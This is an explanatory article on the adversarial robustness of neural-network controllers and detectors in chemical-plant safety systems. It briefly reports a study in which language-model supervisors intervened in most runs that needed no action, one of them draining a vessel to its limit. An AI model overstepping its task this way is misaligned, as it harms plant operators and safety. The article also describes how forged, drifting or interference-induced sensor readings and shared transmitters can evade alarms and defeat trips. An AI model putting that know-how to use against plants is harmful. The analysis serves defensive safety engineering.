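# Adversarial robustness of neural network controllers in safety-instrumented systems

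## Control loops, safety-instrumented systems and where neural networks sit in them

Chemical plants, refineries and gas terminals are controlled automatically. Sensors measure pressure, temperature, level and flow, and a computer opens or closes valves to bring the readings closer to the values operators want. A separate safety-instrumented system (SIS) shuts the process down when a measurement crosses a dangerous limit. Some plants now use a neural network in one of these two systems. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples or by trial and error. Without one, a control engineer would write explicit rules.

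Small, carefully chosen changes to a trained network's inputs can produce large changes in its output. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a network, or a plant that depends on one, stays safe under such changes. The danger in a plant depends on what the network does there and what equipment backs it up if it fails.

### One vessel, two systems

A simple control loop might keep a vessel at 10 bar while gas enters through a feed line. A pressure transmitter sends a reading to a controller every second or so. If the reading is above 10, the controller opens the outlet valve a little; if it is below, the controller closes it a little. This changes the pressure, the transmitter measures it again, and the cycle repeats. The controller and the process together form a closed loop. Most industrial loops use PID control, in which the valve command depends on the present error, its accumulated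 past and its rate of change. A large plant has hundreds of such loops, and the automation that runs them is called the basic process control system.

An ordinary control system can handle routine disturbances, but it may not handle a sudden blockage downstream, and a fault in its own hardware or software can itself be the disturbance. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university course text, gives these as the reasons for adding a safety-instrumented system (SIS), which it divides into sensors, a logic solver and final elements. On the vessel, a dedicated transmitter takes a second pressure measurement. The logic solver, usually a programmable controller, compares that reading with a fixed "high-high" threshold. If the reading exceeds the threshold, the logic solver cuts the signal to a small solenoid valve, and the shutdown valve on the feed line closes. This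 automatic action is called a trip. The chain of sensor, logic solver and final element that performs one such task is a safety-instrumented function, and a single SIS commonly has many of these functions sharing one logic solver.

Suppose the control loop holds the vessel's pressure near 10 bar. An alarm at 12 bar alerts an operator, and if the operator does not act, the SIS trips at 14 bar. A mechanical relief valve, which needs no electronics, opens at 16 bar. Engineers call these layers of protection. If gas escapes anyway, fire and gas detectors can start an emergency shutdown of the whole site.

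The layers help only to the extent that they fail independently. Lundteigen writes that for two safety systems to be independent, each must have its own sensors, logic solver and final elements. Plants do compromise on this, and two systems may share a shutdown valve provided each has its own solenoid. Sharing a sensor is a worse compromise when an attacker is involved, because one false reading then reaches both the controller and the trip logic.

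### How much a safety function must reduce risk

Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, as defined in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The process industry applies these levels through a companion standard, IEC 61511. Engineers use a hazard and risk analysis to decide which level a function needs. For a function that is needed no more than once a year, which the standards call low demand, each level corresponds to a range of average probability of failure on demand (PFD).

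| Level | Average PFD | Demands on which the function fails |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

Accident frequency is roughly demand frequency multiplied by the PFD. If the vessel reaches 14 bar once in ten years and the trip has a PFD of 0.005 (SIL 2), the trip fails to stop the pressure rise about once in 2,000 years. If a worse controller lets the vessel reach 14 bar every year, this becomes once in 200 years, even though the SIS is unchanged and still rated SIL 2.

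The PFD itself is an average over random hardware failures. For a single channel, meaning one sensor or one valve with no spare, a common approximation is

PFD ≈ λ_DU × (T/2 + R) + λ_DD × R

Here λ_DU is the hourly rate of dangerous failures that self-tests miss, λ_DD is the hourly rate of those they catch, T is the time between full manual tests and R is the repair time. An undetected failure lasts half the test interval on average, so the formula uses T/2. The formula does not account for an attacker who forges a reading and chooses its value and timing, so a low PFD does not indicate how the function would respond to such an attack.

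### What a neural controller is, and how small changes can mislead it

A neural controller takes the vector of sensor readings y and returns the vector of control actions u. With one hidden layer the formula is

u = W₂ σ(W₁ y + b₁) + b₂

where the matrices W and the vectors b hold the trained numbers and σ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values by zero. Larger networks repeat the inner step several times.

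Engineers train such controllers in two main ways. One is to have the network imitate model predictive control. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) describes a control hierarchy in which model predictive control sits above the basic loops and coordinates them. At each step, it uses a model of the process to find the sequence of moves that minimizes a predicted objective function within the limits, applies the first move, and repeats the calculation. Because that calculation can be slow, an engineer can run it offline for many thousands of plant states, record each answer, and adjust the network until the sum of squared differences between its outputs and the recorded answers is small. The network then gives an approximate answer almost at once. The original calculation enforces the limits explicitly, but the network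 respects them only to the extent that it reproduces the recorded answers accurately. Model predictive control can also help in obtaining certificates, which the section on building controllers covers.

In reinforcement learning, the network learns without a teacher by trying actions, normally on a simulator. It receives a numerical reward for each result, such as a high score for a steady level and a penalty for steam used. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward. A hazard has no effect on training if the reward omits it or the simulator never produces it.

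An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that someone chooses to do harm, so that the controller receives y + δ instead of the true readings y. It can shift an output much more than random noise of the same size. Suppose an output is the sum of 41 readings, each multiplied by a weight w, and each reading is wrong by an amount ε. If the signs of the errors are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the output typically shifts by about √41, or 6.4, times wε. An attacker who gives every error the harmful sign shifts the output by 41 times wε, even though each error can be within its sensor's ordinary tolerance. A network whose σ replaces negative values with zero is exactly linear over small regions, so the same calculation applies within each region, but with unequal weights.

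Conventional controllers also go wrong when their readings are wrong. If a pressure transmitter reads 0.5 bar low, a PID loop will settle with the vessel 0.5 bar too high, because the accumulated error keeps moving the valve until the reading matches the setpoint. This effect is proportionate and easy to predict, but nothing built into a neural controller guarantees that the same will be true of its response. In a closed loop, an attacker can also alter the readings at every step, so that many small wrong actions add up.

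### Three positions for a learned component

The consequences depend on the network's job. Three jobs cover the cases that matter here, and each goes with a different kind of harm.

| Position | What the learned part does | Usage level in TR 5469 | Attack outcome that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected controller | Moves valves or set-points, with a conventional SIS behind it | C | Unsafe process: the plant leaves its normal limits and depends on the trip |
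| Learned detector | Turns raw signals into a reading or an alarm inside a safety function | A1 (A2 if it only runs diagnostics) | Missed trip |
| Learned trip decision | Decides when to shut the process down | A1 | Missed trip or needless trip |

The usage levels come from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), sets them out in full. Level A1 covers AI inside a safety-related system that can make automated decisions about the system's function. Level A2 covers AI inside such a system that cannot make those decisions, such as AI used for diagnostics. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only while developing the system. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still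 affect it indirectly, and level D covers AI segregated well enough to have no effect on it.

A controller protected by a separate SIS belongs in level C rather than level D, because TR 5469's example for level C is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, as a controller does. For the vessel, ten times as many demands mean ten times as many accidents. If the SIS works, an attacker who can tamper only with the controller's readings will cause a trip and lost production. Causing an accident requires something more, such as a hazard that no safety function covers, a sensor shared by the controller and the SIS, or an SIS that is out of order.

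If a learned detector outputs "no fire" during a fire, the trip will not happen, even if the logic solver and valve work perfectly. Classifying such a detector under TR 5469 takes some judgement. If its alarm alone starts the shutdown, the detector in effect makes the decision, which points to A1 and makes it very similar to a learned trip decision. If the logic solver requires two out of three detectors to agree, each network has less influence, unless one perturbation causes errors in several identical detectors at once.

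A needless trip is less serious than a missed one, but Alhazmi points out that it still causes lost production and puts the plant through shutdown and start-up, the phases in which process-safety incidents concentrate.

### Flame detectors: networks inside certified safety functions

Learned detectors have been in commercial use the longest of the three. The American manufacturer General Monitors (2006) announced in October 2006 that Factory Mutual had certified its FL4000 infrared flame detector, with "neural network technology", for use in hazardous environments. A later certificate for the sister model FL4000H covers functional safety, which the first did not. FM Approvals' *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508* (2024) covers the first three parts of the standard's 2010 edition, including the part on software. FM Approvals declares the FL4000H fit for low-demand safety applications up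 to SIL 3 as a single channel, through its analogue output only. The certificate dates from April 2009, and the current version from May 2024.

Several infrared sensors in the detector view the scene at different wavelengths, and according to the data sheet, General Monitors' *Model FL4000H*, the neural network classifies their signals as fire or non-fire. The manufacturer lists refineries, chemical plants and offshore platforms among the detector's applications. General Monitors' *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors* (2009) gives immunity to false alarms from lightning, reflected sunlight, arc welding and hot objects as the reason for using a network. The same manual assumes that the buyer will install the detector in an SIS. There, the network is meant to prevent needless trips by dismissing signals that resemble fire, but it could also dismiss a real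 fire by mistake.

The certificate puts the detector's PFD at 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, and the single-channel formula reproduces this figure. With λ_DU at 1.28 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, λ_DD at 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, a test every 90 days and repairs that take four hours,

1.28 × 10⁻⁸ × (1,080 + 4) + 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 4 ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁵

Failure rates, test interval and repair time account for the whole number. No term is left over for the chance that a healthy detector looks at a real fire and classifies it wrongly, and the certificate contains no reference to the neural network. (The figure would fall in the SIL 4 band if the detector were the whole function. The logic solver and the valve add their own failure probabilities, and IEC 61508 limits the grade that a device without a spare channel can claim.)

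The detector may still be safe and its certificate correct. IEC 61508 addresses software errors by setting requirements for how engineers develop and check the software, and flame detectors have to pass separate performance tests. Process Worldwide's *Flame Detection for the Oil Industry* reports that the FL4000H is also certified to EN 54-10, a European standard for flame detectors. The manual for its successor, MSA's *FL5000 Multi-Spectrum Flame Detector* (2024), has a chapter on how the device responds to test flames and sources of false alarms. Such tests use a fixed list of fires and nuisance sources. They do not include a search for the infrared pattern that best hides a fire from this particular network, and the SIL 3 certificate is not evidence that anyone has done one. The FL5000 relies on learning at least as much as the FL4000H did. It has three neural networks, according to Envirotech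 Online's *The first high-performance flame detector is first in the industry* (2025).

### A learned controller at a working plant

The best-documented protected controller runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan. Neither PID control nor the plant's advanced control could handle two of the column's valves, so operators adjusted them by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and make the most of waste heat. Yokogawa (2023), the supplier, reports that its reinforcement-learning controller ran the column for 35 consecutive days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, and then for most of a year. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. Steam use fell by 40% compared with manual control.

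In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, says that by 2026 the controller had been in routine production for more than four years without causing problems. The article is conference coverage sponsored by Yokogawa, and all the public performance figures come from the supplier and its customer. The engineers trained the controller on a simulator they had built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and manually entered the ones they accepted. Only then did the controller move the valves itself, within rule-based limits, with the existing alarms and interlocks active and a way for operators to switch it off. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Plant staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*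 recalled that operators phoned during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

This case has two limits as evidence about neural controllers. The algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, uses kernel methods, which represent a learned rule differently from neural networks. The long trial also tested the controller against weather, changing feedstock and plant maintenance, which is what Yokogawa means by "robustness". Yokogawa published no test with deliberately altered readings. The learned component was the controller, which ran in a working plant with a conventional protection system behind it.

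### The Tennessee Eastman process and a reasoning model as supervisor

Few companies will let researchers attack a working column, so most of the research uses simulators. The most familiar is the Tennessee Eastman process, a model of a real chemical plant that engineers at Eastman Chemical published in 1993. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a recycle compressor and a stripper, with 41 measurements and 12 manipulated variables. The process is unstable without control. To represent a plant trip, the simulation stops when reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kPa, reactor temperature reaches 175 °C, or the liquid level in any of three vessels gets too high or too low.

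In the revised version of this benchmark, which Alhazmi used, the simulator checks these limits against the true state of the process rather than the measurements, as if the trip had perfect sensors. Altered readings can therefore drive the plant into a trip, but they cannot prevent one unless researchers rewrite that part of the program. An attack study on the unmodified simulator can show an unsafe process or a needless trip, but not a missed trip.

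In an August 2026 study, Alhazmi put large language models trained for step-by-step reasoning in the role of a control-room supervisor. This supervisor was the learned component, and both the plant and its trip were simulated. The model could not move valves directly, but it could change set-points within fixed limits, switch on ready-made protective control loops, run approved procedures, call for an orderly shutdown or do nothing. A conventional program checked each proposal. Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios, each with three different patterns of measurement noise, for a total of 39 runs.

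Basic control alone ended in a trip in 15 of the 39 runs. Claude Sonnet-5, set to reason at length, kept the plant within its limits in all 39, as did the much cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the advanced control scheme that experts had designed for the process. Sonnet-5 again succeeded in all 39 when Alhazmi removed the checking program. A scripted table of rules also avoided a trip in every run, but it identified the cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous runs, while the model did so in all 15. Three of the 156 runs across all four model configurations ended in a trip. In one of them, GLM-5.2 drained a vessel to its low limit by intervening in a disturbance that would have settled by itself. The models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no intervention, and these interventions were harmless in all but that run.

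This is strong performance. The supervisor belongs at usage level C because, by avoiding 15 trips, it changed the demand rate on the SIS. Alhazmi claims no SIL and leaves the SIS in place. The study used only physical disturbances and injected no sensor faults, so it doesn't show whether a supervisor that works out causes by comparing measurements would notice that a forged reading contradicts the others or would build a confident but wrong diagnosis on it.

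*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, October 2026) proposes a system that is further removed from the controls. It forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel, so that operators can act before the gas reaches its flammable limit and a conventional emergency shutdown begins. Small neural networks estimate the size of the leak, and a statistical model predicts the cloud. The test data came from gas releases in an experimental channel, and the test did not include a trip. Flehmig and colleagues assign the system to level D, but level C seems a better fit going by the example in TR 5469, because the forecast is meant to reduce the demands on the shutdown system. The forecast and the shutdown function read the same sensors in this design, so a forged low reading would reassure the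 operators and also hold back the shutdown.

### How rare learned trip decisions are

In each of these cases, a conventional system makes the final decision to shut down. ENEOS kept its interlocks, Alhazmi and Flehmig and colleagues left the shutdown logic unchanged, and a flame detector normally sends its signal to an ordinary logic solver. Specialists expect this to continue. Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, foresaw AI as part of a safety-instrumented function only "in rare cases". In a study by the assurance company DNV for Norway's offshore safety regulator, *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) do not expect AI in safety functions in the near future, citing the burden of proof that the standards impose. A detector with a neural network had already held a SIL 3 certificate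 for fifteen years, so the forecast was out of date if taken literally, but it is a fair description of trip logic.

The same report explains why a separate safety function will usually protect a neural network controller. Regulations require that function, so they can be less strict about the control software, which lowers the threshold for using AI there. Markussen and colleagues do see one possible role for a learned trip in the longer term. Some shutdowns today start only when a person presses a button, and a model could become a second way to start them. The model could cause a needless trip, but if it failed to act, the operator could still press the button.

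## Stating the safe limits and what an attacker can change

Before anyone can test or prove that a plant is robust to false readings, someone must write down the limits the plant must stay within and the changes to its readings that the claim covers. If the limits are too loose or the range of changes is too narrow, a fragile plant can look robust. The small reactor below illustrates both choices, and later sections use it again.

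### A reactor with one temperature reading

Let x be a reactor's temperature in °C above its set-point, in steps of one minute. The temperature one step later is

x_next = 1.1x + u

where u is the heating (positive) or cooling (negative) that the controller orders. The reaction gives off more heat as it gets hotter, so a deviation grows by 10% a minute if the controller does nothing. The controller receives the reading y = x + d, where d is the error, and orders u = −0.6y. The equipment can deliver at most 5 in either direction, so the rule clips u to the range from −5 to 5. An SIS trips the reactor at x = 20. At x = 40 the hazard begins, and the pressure can burst the vessel.

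This rule is also a small neural network with two hidden units:

u = ReLU(5 − 0.6y) − ReLU(−5 − 0.6y) − 5

The function σ, which replaces negative values with zero, is usually called ReLU (rectified linear unit). At y = 0, the three terms are 5, 0 and −5, so the network's output is zero. At y = 10, both ReLU terms are zero and the network commands full cooling.

When the readings are correct and the command stays between its stops, the deviation halves every minute, because 1.1x − 0.6x = 0.5x. Above x = 50, the deviation grows by more than 5 a minute, and even full cooling can no longer bring it down.

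### Writing "safe" as a formula

For this reactor, "safe" could mean staying below 40, which avoids the accident, or staying below 20, which also avoids the trip. An engineer assessing a controller will usually want the stricter limit, because a controller that relies on the trip has already used up one layer of protection.

Engineers can write such a requirement in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time, so that a computer can check it. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) traces the language to a 2004 paper by Maler and Ničković. "The temperature never exceeds 20" becomes G(x ≤ 20), where G means "at every moment". The letter F means "at some moment", and an interval after either letter limits the period it covers. For a given run of the plant, each formula is either true or false and also has a margin,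 which is positive if the formula is true and negative if it is false.

| Formula | True when | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ c | x is at or below c | c − x |
| not A | A is false | minus the margin of A |
| A and B | both are true | the smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | at least one is true | the larger of the two margins |
| G A | A is true at every moment | the smallest margin of A over the period |
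| F A | A is true at some moment | the largest margin of A over the period |

*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) gives these rules in compact form. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, describe a software library that computes the margins, and illustrate them with two runs of a PID controller that has to keep a signal at or below 1.1. One run has a margin of +0.048, meaning that its signal peaks 0.048 below the limit. The other peaks 0.198 above the limit, so its margin is −0.198. On the reactor, a run that peaks at 2.4 °C has a margin of 17.6 °C to the trip limit. Anyone searching for failures can use the margin to tell which of two safe runs came closer to the limit.

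The formula for a working trip is a little longer:

G(x > 20 → F[0,1] feed valve closed)

In words, whenever the temperature passes 20, the feed valve closes within a minute. A missed trip violates this formula. Needless trips are covered by a second formula, that the SIS trips only if the temperature has passed 20. A run in which the temperature never passes 20 satisfies the first formula without testing the trip. Yamaguchi and colleagues handle this with a variant of the logic that separates inputs from outputs. The margin on the outputs is infinite for such a run, so the engineer can see that the run is no evidence about the trip.

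Other requirements have the same building blocks. *LogiC-Diff* (An, Stankovic and Ma, 2026) uses formulas that require a reading to stay within a band, limit how fast its average moves, require one quantity to follow another within a set time, or require a return to the safe band for a minimum period. The same kinds of rule suit a plant, although the paper's learned component is a forecasting network, tested on recorded traffic, air-quality and drone data with no trip.

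Real plants have several limits at once, and *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) ties those of the Tennessee Eastman process to five critical sensors. If every limit must hold, the overall margin is the smallest individual margin. A margin of 50 kPa can't be compared directly with one of 2 °C, so the engineer should first divide each margin by a suitable scale, such as the distance from normal operation to the limit.

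Margins in value also do not account for time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* distinguishes them from margins in time, which measure how much delay a requirement can tolerate. An SIS needs both, because a valve that takes four minutes to close is too slow if the reactor goes from the trip limit to the hazard in three.

In all these formulas, x must be the true temperature. If a monitor computes the margin from y, an attacker who controls y also controls the computed margin. A simulator can use the true state, as Alhazmi's did, but in a running plant any monitor depends on some sensor.

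### How far a bounded error can push the reactor

Suppose that the attacker can make each reading wrong by at most e, so that d lies between −e and e, and can choose a new value every minute. Between the stops, the closed loop is

x_next = 1.1x − 0.6(x + d) = 0.5x − 0.6d

If x is within 1.2e of the set-point, the two terms are each at most 0.6e in size, so the next temperature is also within 1.2e. A reactor that starts in this band never leaves it, which makes the band an invariant set. The bound is tight because, if the reading is always e too low, the temperature settles where x = 0.5x + 0.6e, which gives x = 1.2e.

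Clipping does not invalidate this result for any error in the relevant range, because it could do so only by weakening a correction that the loop needs. At the hot edge of the band, the lowest reading the attacker can produce is 0.2e, and the controller responds with a correction of 0.12e. This correction stays below the clipping limit of 5 for every e up to about 41 °C.

Errors of up to 2 °C therefore move the reactor temperature by at most 2.4 °C. The temperature can reach the trip limit only if the error reaches about 16.7 °C. This bound is a simple certificate, a proof that covers every sequence of errors in a stated set. Random errors have a much smaller effect. If they are independent and spread evenly between −2 and 2 °C, x has a standard deviation of about 0.8 °C.

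If the attacker can replace the reading altogether, no such bound exists. Any reading below about −8.3 °C makes the controller heat at full power, and after k minutes the temperature is

x = 50(1.1^k − 1)

If the reactor starts at the set-point, this gives temperatures of 5, 10.5, 16.6, 23.2, 30.5, 38.6 and 47.4 °C above it at steps 1 to 7. The reactor passes the trip limit at step 4 and the hazard limit at step 7.

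A conventional proportional controller with the same gain and stops gives the same output for every reading, so all these figures apply to it too. Any controller that acts on one false reading of an unstable process has this weakness. A neural network can also respond in ways nobody designed, and the next section adds a hidden spike to this network's response.

### Choosing the perturbation set

Much research on adversarial perturbations concerns images and usually limits the attacker with a norm, a single number that measures the size of the whole change. *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) lists the three common norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input, the L2 norm is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered inputs, and the L0 norm is the number of inputs that change.

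Someone attacking an image can usually alter every pixel, but only by amounts too small for a person to notice. An intruder in a plant tends to control only a few transmitters but can set those to almost any value. L∞ and L2 bounds are therefore poor descriptions of an intruder who controls four transmitters on one network segment. For the 41 measurements of the Tennessee Eastman process, an L∞ bound allows a small change to every measurement. An L2 bound of ε allows a change of ε to one measurement or about 0.16ε to each of the 41, and it adds squared kilopascals to squared degrees unless someone rescales the measurements.

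For this reason, Zizzo and colleagues argue that norms do not have the same significance in industrial systems. They suggest describing attackers by how many channels they control, what they know about how the process behaves, how freely they can choose when to attack, and whether they must also deceive a human operator. They tested a learned attack detector on recorded data from a water-treatment testbed, with no trip in the setup. They hid a tank overflow from the detector by altering the actuator readings it received, and found that knowing how the process evolves was crucial.

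An attacker who does not need to hide can manage with much less. Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge*, attacked a simulated Tennessee Eastman plant that had conventional controllers and a modelled shutdown, but no learned component. They replaced one sensor's reading with the constant 127. For 15 of the 16 sensors that the controllers used, this shut the plant down within nine hours, and in the fastest case it took about six minutes. When they instead used the highest value each sensor had recorded, the fastest case took 34 minutes on average across 13 operating conditions, and several sensors rarely caused a shutdown at all, so limiting forgeries to plausible values gives a plant some protection. The effect also depends on where the controllers use the reading. Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues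 picked out one sensor from the control diagram alone, because it influences a set-point that several loops share, and forging its reading shut the plant down in about 11 minutes.

These attacks ended in trips, so they are evidence of lost production rather than of accidents.

A perturbation set for a plant must also specify how the error may change over time. The table applies six common choices to the reactor, which starts at the set-point temperature unless the table lists another.

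| Perturbation set | Example | Result on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Bound per reading | Any error up to 2 °C, new each minute | Stays within 2.4 °C |
| Constant bias | Always 17 °C too low | Passes 20 °C at step 7, settles at 20.4 °C |
| Slow drift | Falls behind by a further 0.1 °C a minute | Passes 20 °C at step 169 |
| Replay | Old readings near zero, while x starts at 1 °C | Passes 20 °C at step 32 |
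| Alarm-evading change | Always within 1 °C of a detector's forecast | Passes 20 °C at step 17 |
| One forged sensor | Any value at all | Passes 20 °C at step 4 and 40 °C at step 7 |

In this loop, a constant bias is the worst bounded error because each error pushes the temperature the same way for as long as its effect lasts. This is not true of every loop. With a gain of 1.6 instead of 0.6, the loop would be x_next = −0.5x − 1.6d, and the temperature would swing from side to side. A constant error e would move the temperature by only about 1.07e, while an error that switched sign every minute could move it by 3.2e, provided the command stayed between its stops. A test that tried only constant biases would therefore underestimate the largest deviation by two-thirds.

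Drift avoids triggering checks for sudden jumps. By the time the drifting reading has taken the reactor to 20 °C, the screen shows about 3 °C above the set-point, after rising by only 0.02 °C a minute. Replay requires no knowledge of the process, because the attacker just records normal readings and plays them back. The controller then makes almost no corrections, and the unstable process runs away by itself. A sensor that freezes at the set-point has the same effect.

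The alarm-evading case assumes a detector that runs its own model of the reactor, compares each reading with the forecast and sounds an alarm if they differ by more than 1 °C. It then sets its estimate halfway between the forecast and the reading. An attacker who knows all this can always report 1 °C less than the forecast. The estimate then stays close to the set-point, while the gap between the estimate and the true temperature grows by 10% a minute plus another 0.5 °C. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, call this a zero-alarm attack. They show mathematically, for linear systems with no learned component and no trip, that such attacks may destabilize any process that is unstable without control. Reactors like this one are unstable without control.

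They also define a hidden attack, which sets off alarms exactly as often as ordinary noise does. The definition does not limit the size of a change made while an alarm is sounding, so there is no limit on the states the attacker can reach. Fixed thresholds, such as an alarm at a given pressure, give little or no protection against either attack, since the attacker can report a normal value while the true one moves away.

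Hashemi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the system perfectly and can read and overwrite every sensor at every step. They compare this with designing a building for a thousand-year earthquake. The assumption is reasonable for designing a detector, but it can make a certificate impossible to prove, because a controller that receives only forged readings cannot keep an unstable process stable. The engineer therefore needs to match the set of allowed sensor changes to an actual route into the plant. A bound of 2 °C might suit calibration error or weak interference. For an attacker who can write to the control network, the engineer needs to assume a fixed number of corrupted sensors with no bound on their values. Protection then has to come from other sensors, for example by voting among them, or from the SIS.

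### Readings altered before they are digitized

Network security protects a reading only after the transmitter has digitized it. Before that, the reading is a small voltage or current that other electrical signals can change. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) dates research on such attacks to 2013, when Foo Kune and colleagues used radio signals to alter the readings of microphones and implanted defibrillators. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) lists later demonstrations on phones, drones and power-system equipment.

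The closest evidence to the reactor case comes from *Trick or Heat?* (2019), in which Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues aimed radio interference at commercial temperature-controlled devices in a laboratory. The devices had conventional controllers and alarms, with no learned component and no SIS. In one test, an infant incubator heated its cabin to 38.5 °C in under ten minutes. In another, it let the cabin cool to 29 °C. No alarm sounded in either test. The incubator has an alarm for skin readings more than 1 °C from the preset value, but Tu and colleagues avoided triggering it by using the slow drift described in the table, strengthening the interference gradually while the controller kept correcting for the false readings.

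The reactor's trip limit requires an error of 16.7 °C, which is far outside the tolerance of any working sensor. But Tu and colleagues lowered the reading of an unshielded thermocouple by about 56 °C from a few metres away, so the tolerance on a data sheet does not bound what an attacker can do. Results varied widely with the hardware. A PT100 platinum resistance sensor showed no stable shift under remote interference, while a consumer controller with a resistance sensor misread by more than 30 °C. The amplifier, wiring and shielding appear to matter at least as much as the type of sensor.

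In *PowerRadio*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2024) found a different route, through the ground wires shared by connected devices. They produced constant biases, repeating signals and single pulses on 17 sensors and two commercial systems. They tested on building wiring rather than in a plant, with no learned controller and no trip. These results are a physical reason to include constant and pulsed errors in a perturbation set, even when the communication network is secure.

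An analogue-to-digital converter turns the voltage into numbers by sampling it at intervals. If the voltage swings quickly between samples, the samples can look steady. SecurityWeek's *ADC Attacks Can Cause Damage in Industrial Environments* describes a laboratory demonstration in which Alexander Bolshev and Gabriel Gonzalez, of the security company IOActive, sent a motor a signal that caused damaging vibration but looked normal to the safety system monitoring it. The setup had no learned component. They rated some converters as easy to fool and one as probably impossible to fool, and Gonzalez said that proper filters before the converter would prevent the attack.

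*Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems* (2021) tests a theoretical three-stage stealthy attack on a physical heating process, a small teaching rig with no safety trip. None of these experiments took place in a working process plant, where transmitters may have better shielding. They show that physical interference can cause false readings, but they cannot be used to estimate how likely an attack on a particular plant is to succeed.

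### When the controller and the SIS share a transmitter

Suppose that something drives the reactor towards its hazard once in ten years, for example a controller transmitter that reads far too low. The SIS has its own transmitter and a PFD of 0.005. If it fails, a relief valve opens as the pressure builds up, and that valve fails on 1 demand in 100. If the layers fail independently, the accident frequency is

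0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year

or once in 200,000 years. If the SIS takes its reading from the controller's transmitter, the fault that starts the event also prevents the trip. The engineer can then take no credit for the SIS, and the frequency becomes

0.1 × 0.01 = 1 × 10⁻³ a year

or once in 1,000 years. Sharing one instrument makes the accident 200 times as frequent, even though every component is as reliable as before.

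Nobody has a trustworthy figure to use in place of the initial 0.1 for a deliberate attack, so it makes more sense to calculate the chance of an accident once an attack has begun. With separate transmitters, forging the controller's reading takes the reactor to the trip limit at step 4, which leaves the SIS about three minutes to act before the hazard. The chance of an accident is 0.005 × 0.01, or 1 in 20,000. With a shared transmitter, the SIS never trips, and the chance is 1 in 100. The attacker does not need to forge the shared reading completely, because a constant bias of just over 33.3 °C takes the reactor past 40 °C while the reading stays well below 20 °C.

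The relief valve keeps its credit in both cases because a false reading cannot affect it. Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, similarly note that network attacks cannot reach a mechanical valve with no connection to the control network. They add that a destructive attacker has to understand the process, manipulate it and stop the operators and safety equipment from responding in time. Preparing such an attack has taken as long as seven months in past cases.

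Separate transmitters may still fail together. Tu and colleagues aimed their interference at a thermal chamber with two thermocouples in different places, one of them behind a metal panel, and both readings shifted similarly. If one attack in ten shifted both of the reactor's transmitters, the frequency calculation would give about 1 × 10⁻⁴ a year, some twenty times the figure for full independence. Different sensor types, separate cable routes and separate power supplies can reduce this common weakness much more than adding a second identical transmitter.

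### Triton: an attack on the SIS itself

In 2017, attackers reached the SIS of a working plant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarizes an indictment alleging that an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute and others broke into a foreign refinery between May and September and installed malware, now known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan, on Schneider Electric safety controllers. According to the indictment, the attackers aimed to stop the safety system working while it appeared normal. Instead the malware caused a fault, and the SIS shut the refinery down twice. Cary and Cebul attribute this to an error in the malware's code, without which the attackers could have caused physical damage.

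The Triton malware altered the safety controller's program without falsifying any sensor readings. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), by the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, ICS-CERT, describes how the malware changed the firmware in the controller's memory so that attackers could read and rewrite that memory and run their own code. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the security company Dragos, also describes a tool for replacing safety logic. The trips were real, and the plant's safety system contained no learned component as far as these accounts show.

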